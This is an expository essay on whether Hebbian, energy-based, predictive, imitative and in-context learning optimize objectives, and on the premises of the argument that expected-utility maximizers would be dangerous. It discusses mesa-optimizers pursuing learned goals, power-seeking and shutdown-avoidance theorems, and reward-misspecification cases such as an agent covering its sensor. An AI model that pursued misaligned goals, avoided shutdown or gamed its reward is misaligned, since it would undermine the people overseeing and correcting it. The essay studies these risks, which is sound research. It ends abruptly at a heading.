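# Learning without an explicit objective: Hebbian, energy-based, predictive, imitative and in-context learning, and what they mean for AI risk

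## What it can mean to optimize an objective

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Most current methods adjust numbers inside the program to reduce some measure of error, so it is natural to say that AI systems "optimize". Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous go further and describe a system that maximizes expected utility. Such a system assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility. It then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome that might follow by its probability. For example, a coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the system would choose it over a guaranteed outcome worth 4.

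People seldom describe Hebbian learning, energy-based models, predictive processing, imitation or in-context learning as optimizing an objective. Whether these forms of learning really lack an objective, and whether the arguments about AI risk still apply to systems built on them, depends on what "optimize" means. The word has at least three senses, and a system can optimize in one sense but not in another.

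### One weight and two points

Take a program with a single adjustable number, w, which predicts y by multiplying x by w. Numbers of this kind are *weights*, and a large neural network has billions of them. Suppose the data are two points: y is 2 when x is 1, and y is 3 when x is 2. No value of w fits both, since the first point needs w = 2 and the second needs w = 1.5. One way to grade a compromise is to add up the squared errors:

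L(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²

This number is the *loss*, or training objective. At w = 0 the loss is 13 and its slope is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves w a small step against the slope (here 0.05 times the slope). In three steps, w goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and the loss falls from 13 to 3.4, 1.0 and 0.4. The weight approaches 1.6, where the loss has its minimum of 0.2. With a billion weights the procedure is the same, but there are a billion slopes, one per weight.

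After training, the program takes x = 3 and returns 4.8. It does one multiplication, without using the loss or comparing 4.8 with any other answer. A language model is also trained first and then used. Training adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the *token* (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in existing text. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the model produces text.

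A *learning rule* is the formula for changing the weights. Gradient descent is one example. Researchers have written down other rules that contain no loss, although some of these implicitly perform descent on one.

### Three levels

The three claims concern different things: how the weights change, what the finished system computes, and what it does.

(a) The learning rule lowers some function.

(b) The trained system itself searches for options that score well on some criterion.

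(c) An observer can describe the system's behaviour as maximizing something.

A lookup table can satisfy (a) without (b). Suppose a program predicts temperatures from twelve weights, one per month. Its loss is the sum of squared differences between each weight and the recorded temperatures for that month. Gradient descent moves each weight to the average for its month, so (a) holds. To predict the temperature in July, the program just returns the seventh weight. It doesn't compare alternatives, and calling it a maximizer tells us nothing more about what it does.

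A traditional chess engine is the reverse case. A programmer writes a formula for scoring positions, such as by assigning points to each piece, and a procedure that plays out thousands of continuations and picks the move with the best prospects. Nobody trains the engine and its weights don't change with experience, so (b) holds in full but (a) does not. The engine's behaviour also looks purposeful, but if it ran the same search and then played a random legal move, an observer would see no sign of a goal even though the search was still taking place.

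Only claim (c) is true of a falling stone. The stone has no weights and no search procedure, but its motion can be described as lowering its potential energy, and that description can be used to predict where it will go.

It holds too easily. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object, including the temperature table and the sabotaged engine, perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. In this weak form, (c) is compatible with any behaviour, so no prediction follows from it. An argument about danger needs a stronger form, in which the goal predicts what the system will do in situations nobody has yet observed. For example, if the chess engine's attack is blocked on one side of the board, it attacks on the other, whereas the stone comes to rest on a shelf placed under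 it.

Some cases fall in between, such as the ball in a valley that Alex Flint considers in *The ground of optimization*. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the valley, but if placed beyond the rim it rolls somewhere else or stays put. Every system that tends towards a target has a similar boundary around the states from which it reaches that target. We learn more about a system from how far out this boundary lies than from whether we can write down a function that the system maximizes.

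### The objective used in training and the objective a system learns

Claims (a) and (b) can both be true of one system, with a different criterion in each. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines this possibility and shaped much of the later discussion. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but by this definition the person who designed the cap was an optimizer and the cap is not.

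Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. The networks it produces usually aren't optimizers, but training could produce one that runs its own search, if searching is a good way to do the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. It has its own objective, separate from the training objective, which no programmer wrote. Training favoured the network's objective only because it led to good scores on the training data.

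In their example, a system earns reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either objective. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a system that learned the second objective will navigate skilfully to a red object. This is more worrying than a system that gets lost, because the system is still competent while pursuing the wrong objective. After training, the network's output depends on the criterion inside it and no longer on the reward that shaped it.

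The paper offers evolution only as a rougher analogy. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. It produced human brains, which plan and pursue their own goals, and people sometimes decide not to have children.

The field took two terms from this work. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the designers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting a learned optimizer's objective to match the training objective. Inner alignment is a problem only when training produces an optimizer, and in 2019 the arguments that it would were almost entirely theoretical.

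There is now some direct evidence, mostly from games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move from a single pass over the board, without the full engine's explicit search. This network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so the researchers could alter one square's numbers at a time. Altering the numbers for certain squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network proposed. A simple classifier given the internal numbers could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network rated a single line as best.

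The strict definition of an optimizer requires comparing several continuations and scoring them, so representing one good continuation is not enough. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves, which is closer to what the definition requires. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a mechanistic description of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Training can evidently produce planning that nobody programmed. However, planning helps at nearly every move in chess and Sokoban, so these results are weak evidence about what training on other tasks produces.

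### Selection and control

The strict definition leaves out a lot. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that "optimization" is used for two different kinds of process. A *selection* process generates candidates one after another, gets feedback on the quality of each, and outputs the best. It can discard bad candidates, losing only the time it took to evaluate them. Fitting a weight by gradient descent is selection, and so is a chess engine's search through possible continuations.

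In *control*, the optimizer has only one run and can't go back to try another path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its fins, and each adjustment changes which later ones are available. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user anywhere in space and back, so that the user could search for the target by visiting places.

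The difference between selection and control affects what we can hope to find inside a system. A selection process contains its candidates and scoring rule somewhere in its machinery, but a controller need not contain either. A household thermostat stores its target temperature, but a more complicated feedback system could hold a quantity steady through many sensors and corrections without storing the target in any one place. Demski gives the example of a plant, which achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent representation of a target.

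Selection and control often occur together. A chess program tries to control the course of a real game, in which every move has consequences, by selecting among imagined games. Its model of the game limits how good its search can be, but its success as a controller depends on what happens on the board. Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about where to draw the line, and suggests at one point that the distinction may be more between two ways of analysing a system than between two types of system.

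A system can be harmful even if it does no search. A plant-like controller could push the world hard in a bad direction, but it would be much less likely to do so through a plan that it worked out in advance and concealed, since that kind of deception seems to need something like (b).

Control also suggests a different way to think about goals. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) proposes thinking of a goal as a model of how the world should be, rather than a function that grades every possible world. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by each possible distance in each direction. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, but it shows that a system can steer towards something without a complete ranking of outcomes.

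If a controller's goal need not be written down inside it, an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, which is hard. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, by which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its decisions are well predicted by the hypothesis that it is optimizing a given utility function. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. If there is no cheese, however, every path is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. The same is true of a stone's staying still, because the stone cannot do anything else. MacDermott and colleagues handle both cases with a result that a system cannot count as directed towards something it cannot affect.

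The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse's behaviour in one maze could fit a goal of reaching this piece of cheese, reaching any cheese, or ending its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. They may be right that there is no single universal scale, but experiments can still help distinguish between possible goals. Testing in a maze with blue doors answers the question about red doors well enough to act on, and the question about the cheese has the same form.

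### Five kinds of learning, and the hope attached to them

In *Hebbian learning*, the connection between two units in a network grows stronger when they are active together. An *energy-based model* gives low numbers to configurations that fit the data and high numbers to the rest, and produces an answer by searching for a configuration with a low number. *Predictive processing* is a theory of the brain, and a family of algorithms, in which a system keeps predicting its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. *Imitation learning* trains a system to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. *In-context learning* happens when a language model gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

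There are different reasons to hope that each of these kinds of learning is safer. A Hebbian rule uses only information available at each connection, so there seems to be no overall target for the system to push to an extreme. A system that settles into a low-energy state, or that predicts its input well, has reached a resting point, whereas a maximizer always has more to gain. An imitator should act much as people do, and refrain from what they refrain from. Whatever a model learns from its context is lost once the context is gone.

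Several of these hopes start from a claim about one level and draw a conclusion about another. The Hebbian hope is about (a), from which we can't directly infer what the trained network computes. Energy-based models explicitly minimize something each time they produce an answer, so the hope about them has to rest on what they minimize. The hope about imitators concerns (c), and it would have to hold even though imitating a planner well involves planning.

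### Why expected-utility maximizers get so much attention

Nobody has shown that a leading AI model contains a utility function over outcomes, and people do not behave as if they had one. Writing about AI risk therefore needs to justify its focus on expected-utility maximizers. The usual justification is that a sufficiently capable system will avoid decisions that work against each other, and that a system whose decisions are consistent in this sense acts as if it maximized expected utility. Concluding that such a system would be dangerous requires further premises.

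In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argues that we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it behaves consistently. Some utility function fits any behaviour at all, even that of a robot that only twitches, so we can't conclude from the fit that a system is pursuing anything. This is also the weakness of (c). Shah does expect that a system that maximized an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, but objects to inferring goal-directedness from intelligence alone, without further facts about how people build these systems.

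Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace starts from the same observation about twitching creatures, but argues that the pressure towards consistency still drives systems towards pursuing goals. For example, an AI agent that keeps undoing its own work fails at most long tasks, so its developers will train that out of it. Grace also restates the worry without referring to utility: systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at getting what they aim for, so any mismatch between their goals and ours is a serious risk.

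Researchers also focus on maximizers because they are a convenient model. The mathematics of expected utility is precise and well developed, while there is much less theory for systems whose goals are partial, shifting or in conflict. But people who use this model are tempted to assume that a system has a simple, fixed goal about the whole future, which the mathematics does not imply.

Shah seems right about the logic, and Grace about where the pressure comes from. If so, the case for danger has to draw on facts about training, which differ between methods. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward followed them, and developers now use it to reward language models for completing long tasks correctly. That selects fairly directly for systems that bring about results, while training a model to predict the next token of existing text doesn't obviously do so.

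## The argument from expected utility to danger, and its premises

People who argue that a capable AI system would be dangerous because it maximizes expected utility rely on several claims at once, and their critics often attack different ones. We can separate the argument into five premises:

1. *Coherence*: capable systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility.
2. *Outcome*: this utility will concern lasting states of the world, and not the act or prediction itself.
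3. *Search*: the systems will find new means to their ends, including means that nobody showed them.
4. *Convergence*: power, resources and survival help with most ends.
5. *Misfit*: the systems' ends will differ from what people want.

Together these premises imply that a capable system will look for ways to gain power and avoid shutdown, in pursuit of ends that people do not share. They do not settle whether it would succeed. Removing any one premise makes the conclusion much weaker. For example, a system that has bad ends but cannot find new means to them can do harm only in ways it has already learned.

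### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The coherence premise draws on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, and the way this agent ranks *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms, or conditions on the ranking:

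- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, but not when the chance of Z is high enough.
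- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

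Σ p(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)·u(o),

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities of o in X and in Y. In other words, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of u.

We can work out the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the best outcome is a car and the worst is nothing, and give these the utilities 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 30% chance of the car, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists. Independence lets us replace the bicycle with that gamble in any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of winning the car, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all the utilities or adding a million to each would not change any choice.

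### Money pumps

The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI system will satisfy them. The reason usually given is that agents that violate the axioms can end up paying money and getting nothing in return.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a candidate for a university job in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is larger. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less,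 and the dean can repeat the trades.

These preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity. But a candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the full $60 loss by reasoning backwards. The candidate would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A and $60 less. Refusing the second means keeping C and having paid only $20, which the candidate prefers. The candidate therefore stops after one swap, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to the original.

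Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. With the same contracts, the dean first offers to confirm A for $20 and end the negotiation. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for free, and then, if refused again, C for free. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. But at the last offer, the candidate would take C because they prefer it to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, so the candidate, who prefers B to C, would take B. Refusing the first offer would then lead to B, and the candidate prefers A to B even with $20 less. Because the candidate foresees this, they pay $20 for a contract they already had.

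Gustafsson constructs money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. An agent that violates continuity may pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.1% risk or one a billion times smaller. That looks odd, but the loss is not guaranteed, because the agent avoids a risk in return for its penny.

### From money pumps to AI

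Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applies this kind of reasoning to machines in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. No consistent price of oranges in apples explains her trades. Alice's strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

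The consistent prices need not exist in anyone's head. Yudkowsky also describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator buys a liver transplant that saves one life for $1,000,000 and turns down a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, swapping the two would save more people for less money. An administrator who makes every such swap will behave, apart from some complications about large purchases, as if a life had a fixed price in dollars, even if they find the idea repugnant.

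Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent is not defeating its own purposes, we can treat it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a far more capable machine would still look coherent to us because we could not spot its remaining mistakes.

### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that nobody has proved that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley examines the theorems that writers on AI cite for this claim. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with expected utility and does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem states, roughly, that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it applies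 only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent at first, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because the egg with a dollar must score higher than the egg alone, so the album's score cannot equal both.

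An agent with such a gap could be caught in a money pump. It might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up with something it likes less than what it had, though its preferences do not force it to make either swap. Thornley suggests that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, following this rule never requires it to act against a preference.

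Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By this standard, the egg that the agent gave up earlier is irrelevant to whether it should now accept the egg minus a dollar. This is a serious objection to Thornley's rule as an account of what rationality requires. It matters less for predicting how machines will behave, since developers could build the rule into a system even if philosophers reject it.

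In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI system behaves, not how it decides. Bales doesn't develop the point, but the egg example illustrates how the argument might go. An agent that gives up the egg for the album and then refuses to swap back acts just like an agent that preferred the album all along.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule can also miss good options. In the comments on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, one reader imagines a person who turns down a first suitor, finds all the later ones less appealing, and refuses them because of the rule. If this person has no preference between marrying and staying single, their strategy is not dominated, but they may have missed a lot.

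The follow-up states the disputed claim as a precise conjecture about games and refutes it with a counterexample. The player can refuse to play, or can choose a number by counting up one turn at a time and stopping. The player loses if the chosen number matches a secret whole number, and wins otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number might be the losing one. But it does not maximize expected utility, because there are infinitely many numbers, and whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number is unlikely enough to be a good bet. The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers. With 1,000 equally likely numbers, refusing does maximize expected utility for a player who thinks losing is at least 999 times as bad as winning is good. The post uses the complete class theorem to prove the conjecture for games in which only the first move matters, and leaves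 it open for games with a fixed maximum length.

Thornley is therefore right that the general theorem is missing. One can still argue that inconsistency often leaves an agent worse off, but the strength of that argument depends on how much worse off.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Bales doubts that inconsistent preferences harm an agent enough to be worth eliminating. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about its inconsistent preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection from the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, such as lies, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market. The computation and training needed to remove every inconsistency might be better used to learn about the stock market.

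Successful institutions often have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a company's three board members rank three plans. Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a circle like the job candidate's. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Bales also cites observations that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because richer preferences have more ways to conflict.

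Bales concludes that developers' efforts to make AI competent will push it towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a real threat, but may not bring it very close. This weaker premise is plausible, and researchers can measure how far it holds for language models. It may also be all that the argument needs, since a system can pursue an end effectively while making some inconsistent choices.

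### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if a system were fully coherent, we couldn't infer its goals or predict its behaviour from that alone. As Rohin Shah's objection in the previous section implies, any behaviour maximizes some utility function over *histories*, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions.

This is true even of a money pump's victim. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to have lost three pennies for nothing, but it may have got what it wanted each time. It may prefer having a banana at time 1 to having an apple then, a carrot at time 2 to a banana then, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot then.

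To block this escape, Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. An AI system's preferences need not follow that restriction. Alice's trades were foolish only because we assumed that she wanted fruit. If she had wanted to trade for its own sake, the trades would have given her what she wanted. Money-pump arguments assume that an agent cares about what it ends up with, so they cannot be a reason to think that it does.

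The outcome premise has to supply this by restricting the utility function to lasting states of the world, such as how much fruit there is, and excluding the system's own acts as ends in themselves. The conclusion about power also requires the ends to be broad. Bales gives the example of a function that awards one point for each chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system with this function always has a use for more time and more computers, while a system whose function rewards only winning the present game has much less use for them. The probabilities need restricting too, because otherwise we could describe Shah's twitching robot as trying to win chess games under the false belief that twitching wins them.

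Evidence for these restrictions has to come from outside the theorem. Bales suggests studying current training methods, assuming future systems will build on them, or arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. Bales also asks whether the expected-utility model would still add much once we knew a system's goals. For many purposes it probably would not, because a system that reliably pursues broad, lasting goals is a concern whether or not its choices satisfy all four axioms.

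### Finding new means

A system might care about the state of the world and still know only a few ways to change it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so it never finds the treasure elsewhere, and changing the rewards for that treasure doesn't affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore the nearby rooms will fetch a key or a sword, depending on which is worth more.

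Turner and Tadepalli call an algorithm *retargetable* if we can redirect it from one kind of result to another by changing a setting such as the reward. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many tasks. They also argue that the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they could not learn sequences of actions long enough to resist their designers, not because resisting would have been a bad strategy.

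In this example, the exploring happens during training, and the finished player might only repeat what worked. The search premise requires the trained system itself to find means that did not occur in its training, for instance by planning with a model of the world, as a chess engine does with a model of the game.

### Power as a means to most ends

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the convergence premise mainly to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). They argued that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them even if we don't know what the agents ultimately want. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. One such goal is survival, because a system that has been shut down can no longer make paperclips, cure diseases or win at chess. Others are acquiring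 resources, gaining information and protecting one's goals from change.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for agents in simple, fully known environments. One part of their main example works like this. An agent can shut down, in which case it stays off forever, or go right and settle in either of two connected rooms. Each of the three states carries a reward. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

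| Reward when off | Reward in room 1 | Reward in room 2 | Best long-run choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six because there are two rooms and only one way to be off. The theorem generalizes this count. If one set of options contains a copy of another set (the same structure with different labels), then for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. So if an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and can settle in at least two states other than shutdown, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

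Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s if each step counts γ times as much as the one before. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of being in either room is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers, because the agent can settle in the better room.

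The theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli removed this restriction and showed that retargetability is enough. Their result applies even to an agent that picks one of the three states at random and so ends up in a room two times out of three. Such an agent would not give up anything to stay on, so a "tendency to seek power" in this sense can be very weak.

Convergence depends on the outcome premise, that the agent cares about where it ends up and not just which actions it takes. Suppose that a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless its first move is down. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most assignments of reward favour moving down, because a living player can reach many more places. If rewards depend only on the first move, most assignments favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies.

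Tarsney proves more general results, for an expected-utility maximizer whose utilities we know almost nothing about. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. This is because, whatever the agent's favourite lottery was before, it can now get one with slightly more probability on an outcome it likes better.

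Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing what the agent wants, we can't say which position is more powerful in a sense that predicts its choice.

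The prediction is firmer for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximizer would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or trying to get it would sacrifice too much. The results are less informative about a world with many competing powers, where no agent has a realistic chance of gaining that much. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization without defending it, and is sceptical of the argument that training will produce it.

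Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes catastrophe likely. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for danger works only if agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and neither the usefulness of power nor a tendency to avoid shutdown establishes that they would.

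Thorstad also uses the counting argument's own reasoning to challenge it. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of rewards favour going there. If we think real agents would go there, we have an easy safety measure. If we think they would see Dreamland as no different from being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

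This is a good objection to counting reward functions as if each were equally likely. Nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random, and Turner and colleagues note that designers try to choose good rewards. But the convergence premise doesn't depend on that count. A system whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, whatever the other possible reward functions favour. The remaining question is how likely training is to produce a system that has a goal like that and nothing else that restrains it.

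### Ends that differ from ours

People might welcome a system that seeks power for purposes they share, so the argument also needs the misfit premise. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals. This allows for misfit but does not make it likely, and the case that it is likely is based on how systems are trained.

Misfit can arise when designers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Misfit can also arise when a system learns a goal that fits the training data but not new situations, as with the red doors in the previous section. Thorstad's example is an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

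Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but asks how large they will be. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to take over the world. The serious cases so far involve very simple systems, and language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

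Thorstad is right that the argument needs a large misfit and that small examples do not establish one. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it indicates that the model can identify what people would object to, but not that it would act on that knowledge during a long task. Explaining the purpose of gardening to the tomato agent would not have changed what its training rewarded.

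### Which premises depend on how a system learned

Of the argument's premises, instrumental convergence depends least on how a system learns. If a system has broad and lasting goals, whether money or survival would help it achieve them is a fact about the world, and is the same whether the system learned by imitation or was programmed by hand. The orthogonality thesis also doesn't depend on the learning method.

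Coherence depends partly on the training method. Developers want competent products, which pushes all kinds of systems towards consistent choices, but some training methods penalize inconsistency over long tasks and others have little effect on it. Misfit depends on what the training signal was and how closely it matched what people wanted, and a flawed reward leads to different mistakes than a flawed demonstration.

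The outcome and search premises depend most directly on learning. Training determines whether a system comes to prefer some lasting states of the world to others, and whether it can find methods that were not in its training for reaching the states it prefers.

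## When a learning rule can be rewritten as descent on a function

The hope that Hebbian learning is safer depends on the claim that its learning rule has no objective. We can check such claims mathematically, with a strict test and a looser one.

We can write a learning rule as dθ/dt = g(θ), where θ is the list of all the weights and g(θ) is the direction and speed at which the rule changes them. Real training changes the weights in discrete steps, but this continuous version approximates it well when the steps are small.

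### The symmetry test

The strict test is whether g is the downhill slope of some function L, so that g = −∇L, where the gradient ∇L is the list of L's slopes, one per weight. If so, the derivative of g's first component with respect to the second weight and the derivative of its second component with respect to the first weight are both second derivatives of L with a minus sign, and they differ only in the order of differentiation. For a smooth function the order makes no difference, so the two are equal. The same is true for every pair of weights, so the matrix of partial derivatives of g is symmetric. Conversely, if g is smooth for all values of the weights and this matrix is symmetric everywhere, then g is the downhill slope of some function.

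Take two weights, x and y, and the loss L = ½(x² + y²), a round bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0). Gradient descent on L is the rule (−x, −y), which moves straight to the bottom. Compare it with

g = (−x − 2y, 2x − y).

The derivative of the first component with respect to y is −2, and the derivative of the second with respect to x is 2. So this rule is not gradient descent on L or any other function.

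*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits any such matrix of derivatives into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose entries change sign when we swap rows and columns. In this example, the symmetric part gives the inward pull (−x, −y) and the antisymmetric part gives the rotation (−2y, 2x). Together they make the weights spiral into the bottom of the bowl.

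### The looser test: a Lyapunov function

The spiralling rule fails the symmetry test but still lowers the loss. To find how fast L changes, multiply each slope of L by the speed of that weight and add the results:

x(−x − 2y) + y(2x − y) = −(x² + y²).

This is negative everywhere except at the bottom. With each full turn, the distance to the bottom shrinks by a factor of about 23.

A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that never increases as a system changes. Any constant meets that definition, so here the function must also fall whenever the weights are moving. The looser test is whether a learning rule has such a function. The spiral passes this test, with L as the function.

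Pure rotation, (−y, x), fails both tests. L changes at the rate −xy + xy = 0, so the weights circle the bowl at a constant height. No other function can decrease steadily along this path either, because the weights return to their starting point after one turn, and the function would need a lower value there than it had at the start.

Researchers have asked both questions about Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning, and about contrastive divergence, a way of training energy-based models.

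### Every effective rule is a kind of gradient descent

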